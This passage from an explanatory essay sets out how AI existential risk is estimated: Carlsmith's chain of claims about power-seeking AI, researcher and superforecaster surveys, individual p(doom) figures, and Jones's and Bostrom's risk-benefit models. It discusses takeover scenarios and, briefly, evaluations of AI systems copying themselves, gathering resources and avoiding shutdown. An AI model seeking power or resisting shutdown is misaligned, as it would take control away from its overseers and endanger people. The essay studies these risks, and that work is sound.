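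Sceptics can fairly ask what would change the other side's mind. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews with 20 people who study or campaign on AI safety and who remained as committed as ever after a run of setbacks. Three years without a catastrophe should not have changed their views much. Someone who in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent a year would have seen an 86 per cent chance of getting through the next three years without one. Someone who thought the danger began only with much stronger machines would have expected no catastrophe by now. Coxon's five years and Marcus's answer that nothing of the kind will happen by 2030 are better tests.

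## How the danger has been estimated and weighed against the benefits

Few people accept every argument for or against the danger of losing control, and many researchers now express how far they are convinced as a probability. Insiders call it p(doom), short for the probability of doom. Such numbers make views easier to compare, but only if people say what they mean by doom, what period the estimate covers, and what precautions they assume companies and governments will take.

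### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith divided the danger into six claims about the years up to 2070. In 2021 he gave each claim a probability assuming all the earlier ones were true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 65% |
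| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways nobody intended and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

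Carlsmith doubted the third and fifth claims most. He thought people would probably contain power-seeking machines, because a frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws and international agreements.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent. Raising just the two 40 per cent figures to 57 per cent would be enough to produce that change. Raising each of the first five figures by 10 to 15 points would give about 16 per cent, and lowering them by as much would give about 1 per cent. Few people can tell whether they think such a claim is 40 or 55 per cent likely, so this method can't distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 16. Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable, but he gave numbers because readers would learn even less about where they disagree with him from a phrase like "significant risk".

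### Whether a long chain is improbable

Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, thinks the argument is less convincing because every such scenario needs a long sequence of conditions. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, he wrote in 2017 that the catastrophe is averted if any one of them fails. He quoted Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering, who listed five conditions: people build a machine equal to a human, the machine comes to understand how it works, it makes itself superintelligent, it starts to consume resources, and people fail to pull the plug. Winfield concluded that the risk was "improbable" but not impossible.

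The number of conditions Winfield lists shows little without an estimate of how likely each one is. If the five conditions are independent, the chance that all of them come true is about 3 per cent when each has a 50 per cent chance, and about 59 per cent when each has a 90 per cent chance.

The conditions may also share a cause. Suppose that controlling advanced machines is equally likely to turn out easy or hard, and that each of the five conditions has a 10 per cent chance of holding if it is easy and a 90 per cent chance if it is hard. Someone who considered each condition separately would give it a 50 per cent chance and multiply the five chances to get 3 per cent. The true figure is about 30 per cent, because if control is hard, all five conditions are likely to hold.

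Carlsmith's method avoids this error in principle, since each of his figures assumes that the earlier claims are true. But he warns that people may find this hard to imagine properly. To estimate the probability of the fifth claim, for example, they have to picture a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. That damage might show that human controls are weak, which would make disempowerment more likely, or it might alarm governments into acting, which would make it less likely.

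His calculation also covers only one route to catastrophe. If displacement and deliberate misuse each had an independent 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe as well, the total would be about 14 per cent. A forum post, *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, adds up several routes and arrives at 26 per cent for an AI catastrophe of any kind, including 14.3 points for catastrophes from which humanity could recover. The inputs are guesses, but the sum illustrates how the total risk from AI can be high even if the risk of takeover is low.

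Nate Soares reversed the argument in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), arguing that survival requires a chain of successes. Engineers must solve the technical problem, the organisation that builds the machine must use the solution well, and the state of the world must allow it to. If each had a 50 per cent chance, humanity's chance of survival would be 12.5 per cent. Either side can make an outcome look unlikely by dividing it into more steps, so the number of steps should carry little weight.

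### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, ran the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered it, and nearly all the questions were repeated from 2016 and 2022 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. Of these researchers, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

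The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. The median shows what a typical researcher estimated, but someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right should use the mean.

The wording of the questions made a large difference. Another group of respondents was asked about such an outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, which is only one way AI could cause it. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, higher than the median for the broader question, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely. Wording also affected the forecast dates. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50 per cent for machines being able to do every occupation until 2116.

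*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the first of these dates had been 2060 only a year earlier. It adds that researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented in such surveys, and that none of them has a track record of predicting general intelligence, because nobody has built it yet. Experts also disagree widely about much narrower questions. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave at least an 81 per cent chance that AI would by 2040 solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, while another quarter gave 30 per cent or less.

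Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people attending an event at Harvard University answered a similar question. Before the event began, their median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. The organisers had changed the question slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, which may have affected the answers, but people who choose to attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be worried about it already.

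### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers estimated the risks to humanity up to 2100. They worked in teams over several months and could win money for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent, and debate between the groups did little to narrow the gap.

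By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had been settled, and neither the superforecasters nor the experts had done clearly better overall. Both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' low figure for extinction because of their earlier record, although being wrong about a mathematics contest doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction.

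The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about catastrophe again between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The question was about an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of all people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave such a catastrophe a 2 per cent chance by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10 per cent chance if AI could by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raised the risk by leaving society less time to adapt.

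The panel's experts and superforecasters were much closer on smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and members of the public gave 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Some thought early disasters would lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

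### What individuals said in 2026

Individual estimates reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a 10 per cent risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate".

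In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gave a 4 per cent chance of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year, and 15 per cent within three. A steady 4 per cent a year would add up to only 11.5 per cent over three years, so his figures imply that he expected the annual risk to grow. He described them as a way of stating his beliefs, not the output of a model.

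In November he said that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin summarised this as about 10 per cent. But in ratio terms, any figure above roughly 3 per cent is closer to 10 than to 1, so the remark would also fit his September estimate. He seems to have become more worried, since Infobae reports that in two months he raised his probability of sustained acceleration in AI progress from 50 per cent to about two thirds.

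Christiano also said in his lecture that takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the real risk was much lower, because he didn't expect them to do that. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, applied the coin flip to the next year or so, though Christiano had not tied it to that period. The article also quotes Christiano as giving "maybe 20 percent" to a wider outcome, in which misaligned AI stops people from living normally within a year, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage.

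| Person | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, November | Takeover | Development as fast and easy as possible | About 50% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Extinction | Not stated | About 10% |
| Soares, 2025 | Extinction | Development continues on its present course | At least 95% |
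| Yampolskiy | "Doom" | Not stated | 99.99% |
| LeCun | "Doom" | Not stated | No figure; much less likely than nuclear holocaust |

Axios collected the last two of these estimates, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and from LeCun. It notes that some people use "doom" to mean only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. People who give the same number may therefore be predicting different things, and some of the gap between differing estimates may come from how "doom" is defined. Hinton himself has said that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

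Someone at an AI company who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent may mean that they are very uncertain about something new. Outsiders compare the figure with the risks they accept in ordinary life. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of catastrophe. An aviation engineer can base an estimate on millions of flights, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. That uncertainty might explain why someone says 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, but anyone who believes the 10 per cent figure should treat the danger as seriously as any other one in ten risk.

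### Why the estimates differ

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied where optimists and pessimists disagree. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman interview podcast between 2018 and March 2026. The models sorted the guests' premises into present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. The researchers then compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones.

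About 40 per cent of the underlying disagreements concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts, 19 per cent present facts and 11 per cent values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether AI can be kept under control. LeCun expects abilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks many well-behaved AI systems could contain the failures of others. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and stresses that an existential catastrophe allows no second attempt.

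Across all the AI topics on the podcast, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The optimists' chains of premises were nearly as long, which is another problem for Shermer's argument. The study did not assess which side is right. Its findings are also limited because one host chose the guests and language models sorted the arguments, though two human reviewers found no invented content in a sample of 200 arguments.

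Disagreements about causes and forecasts should shrink as evidence accumulates, but they may do so slowly. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who differed sharply. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent, and neither moved far towards the other. The researchers looked for tests that could change minds before 2030. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the result to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the groups.

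The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Many sceptics in this study evidently thought such harm was possible but far off.

Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent is equivalent to about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, so inexpensive safeguards make sense whichever group is right. Giving up superintelligence altogether is harder to justify from these estimates, because that decision depends on how large the risk is and on what people would lose by forgoing the technology.

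### How much risk the benefits could justify

Researchers expect large benefits as well as dangers. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but almost half of them gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for faster economic growth. Suppose a person can either keep today's life or accept some risk of death in return for 20 times as much consumption. Today's life is worth 6 units of utility, meaning that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. This is roughly the value implied by Americans' willingness to pay for safety.

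The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Suppose utility is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Utility is then 6 today and about 9 if consumption rises 20-fold. The person should accept a risk p if (1 − p) × 9 is more than 6, which means any risk below about 33 per cent.

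With a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Utility is then 7 − 1/c, so increasing consumption (c) from 1 to 20 raises utility only from 6 to 6.95, and the person should accept a risk of no more than about 14 per cent.

| Consumption multiplied by | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
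|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 20 | 33% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 14% |

With a risk aversion of 2, utility can never rise above 7, so no amount of wealth would justify a risk of more than one in seven. A person who already lives comfortably gains little from more goods but would lose everything by dying. This limit, about 14 per cent, lies between the median (5 per cent) and the mean (16.2 per cent) of the researchers' survey, so someone with these preferences would accept the gamble at the median estimate but refuse it at the mean.

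The case for taking large risks with AI depends much more on whether it would cure diseases and slow ageing than on whether it would make people rich. Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI reduced mortality as well as raising consumption, because extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra consumption does. With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk would rise from 14 to 57 per cent if success also doubled a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80.

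### What delay would cost

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) centres on the prospect of longer lives. Bostrom likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist.

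In one simple calculation, Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the health of a 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Building it would increase expected lifespan as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400). Bostrom also considers models in which extra years are worth less than the first ones and safety improves over time, and high risks are often still acceptable in these models.

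Delaying superintelligence might still be better than building it as soon as possible, because waiting could make it safer. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent most of these deaths if it went well, but has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if people build it now. For people alive today, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk below about 19.4 per cent, and waiting five years if it cut the risk below about 17 per cent. Even someone who ignores future generations should therefore favour delay as long as each year removes more than about 0.6 percentage points of risk.

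Bostrom concludes that in many cases the best course is to move quickly until people are able to build superintelligence, then pause briefly before using it fully. Safety researchers would learn fastest during that pause because they could study the actual system. This is consistent with the arithmetic, but it depends on developers still being in control at that point and being willing to wait. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

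The surgery comparison also leaves out other treatments. Ordinary medical research, helped by AI systems much weaker than a superintelligence, might extend lives at far lower risk. Any such progress would reduce what people lose by waiting for superintelligence.

### Future generations, consent and who gains

Extinction would also prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later. At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, 130 billion people would be born over the next thousand years. If preventing a birth is as bad as a death, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 20 years, even if 60 million people died in each of those years. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted all the people who might live if humanity settled the stars, and calculated that one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

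Bostrom's two papers reach such different results mainly because they count different people. Some philosophers hold that failing to create someone harms nobody, since there is no one to be worse off. But a person who accepts that view can still think the end of human history would be a great loss, for example because nobody would continue the projects people now care about.

Consent is another difficulty. A surgeon asks the patient first, but a decision to build superintelligence would impose the same risk on everyone, and people could reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose success would give everyone 40 more years. To maximise expected years of life, someone with 5 years left should accept a risk of death of up to 89 per cent, while someone with 60 years left should accept no more than 40 per cent. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute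 commissioned in 2025, 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns on this subject, so its wording may have influenced the answers.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since governments allow flying and nuclear power without it. However, voters can remove a government that takes risks they dislike, and courts can make an airline pay for its accidents. Neither remedy would be possible after a company's mistake had killed everyone.

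Jones's calculation assumes that the person who takes the risk also receives the gain. A 20-fold average increase could leave some people with a thousand times as much and others with only twice as much. With logarithmic utility, the first group should accept a risk of up to 54 per cent and the second only 10 per cent. People who lost their wages and received nothing in return would have no reason to accept any risk. Those who decide whether to build superintelligence are likely to own shares in the companies that build it, so they may judge the gamble worthwhile when most people should not. A government could tax the gains and share them out, but everyone would still face the risk of extinction, including those who gained nothing.
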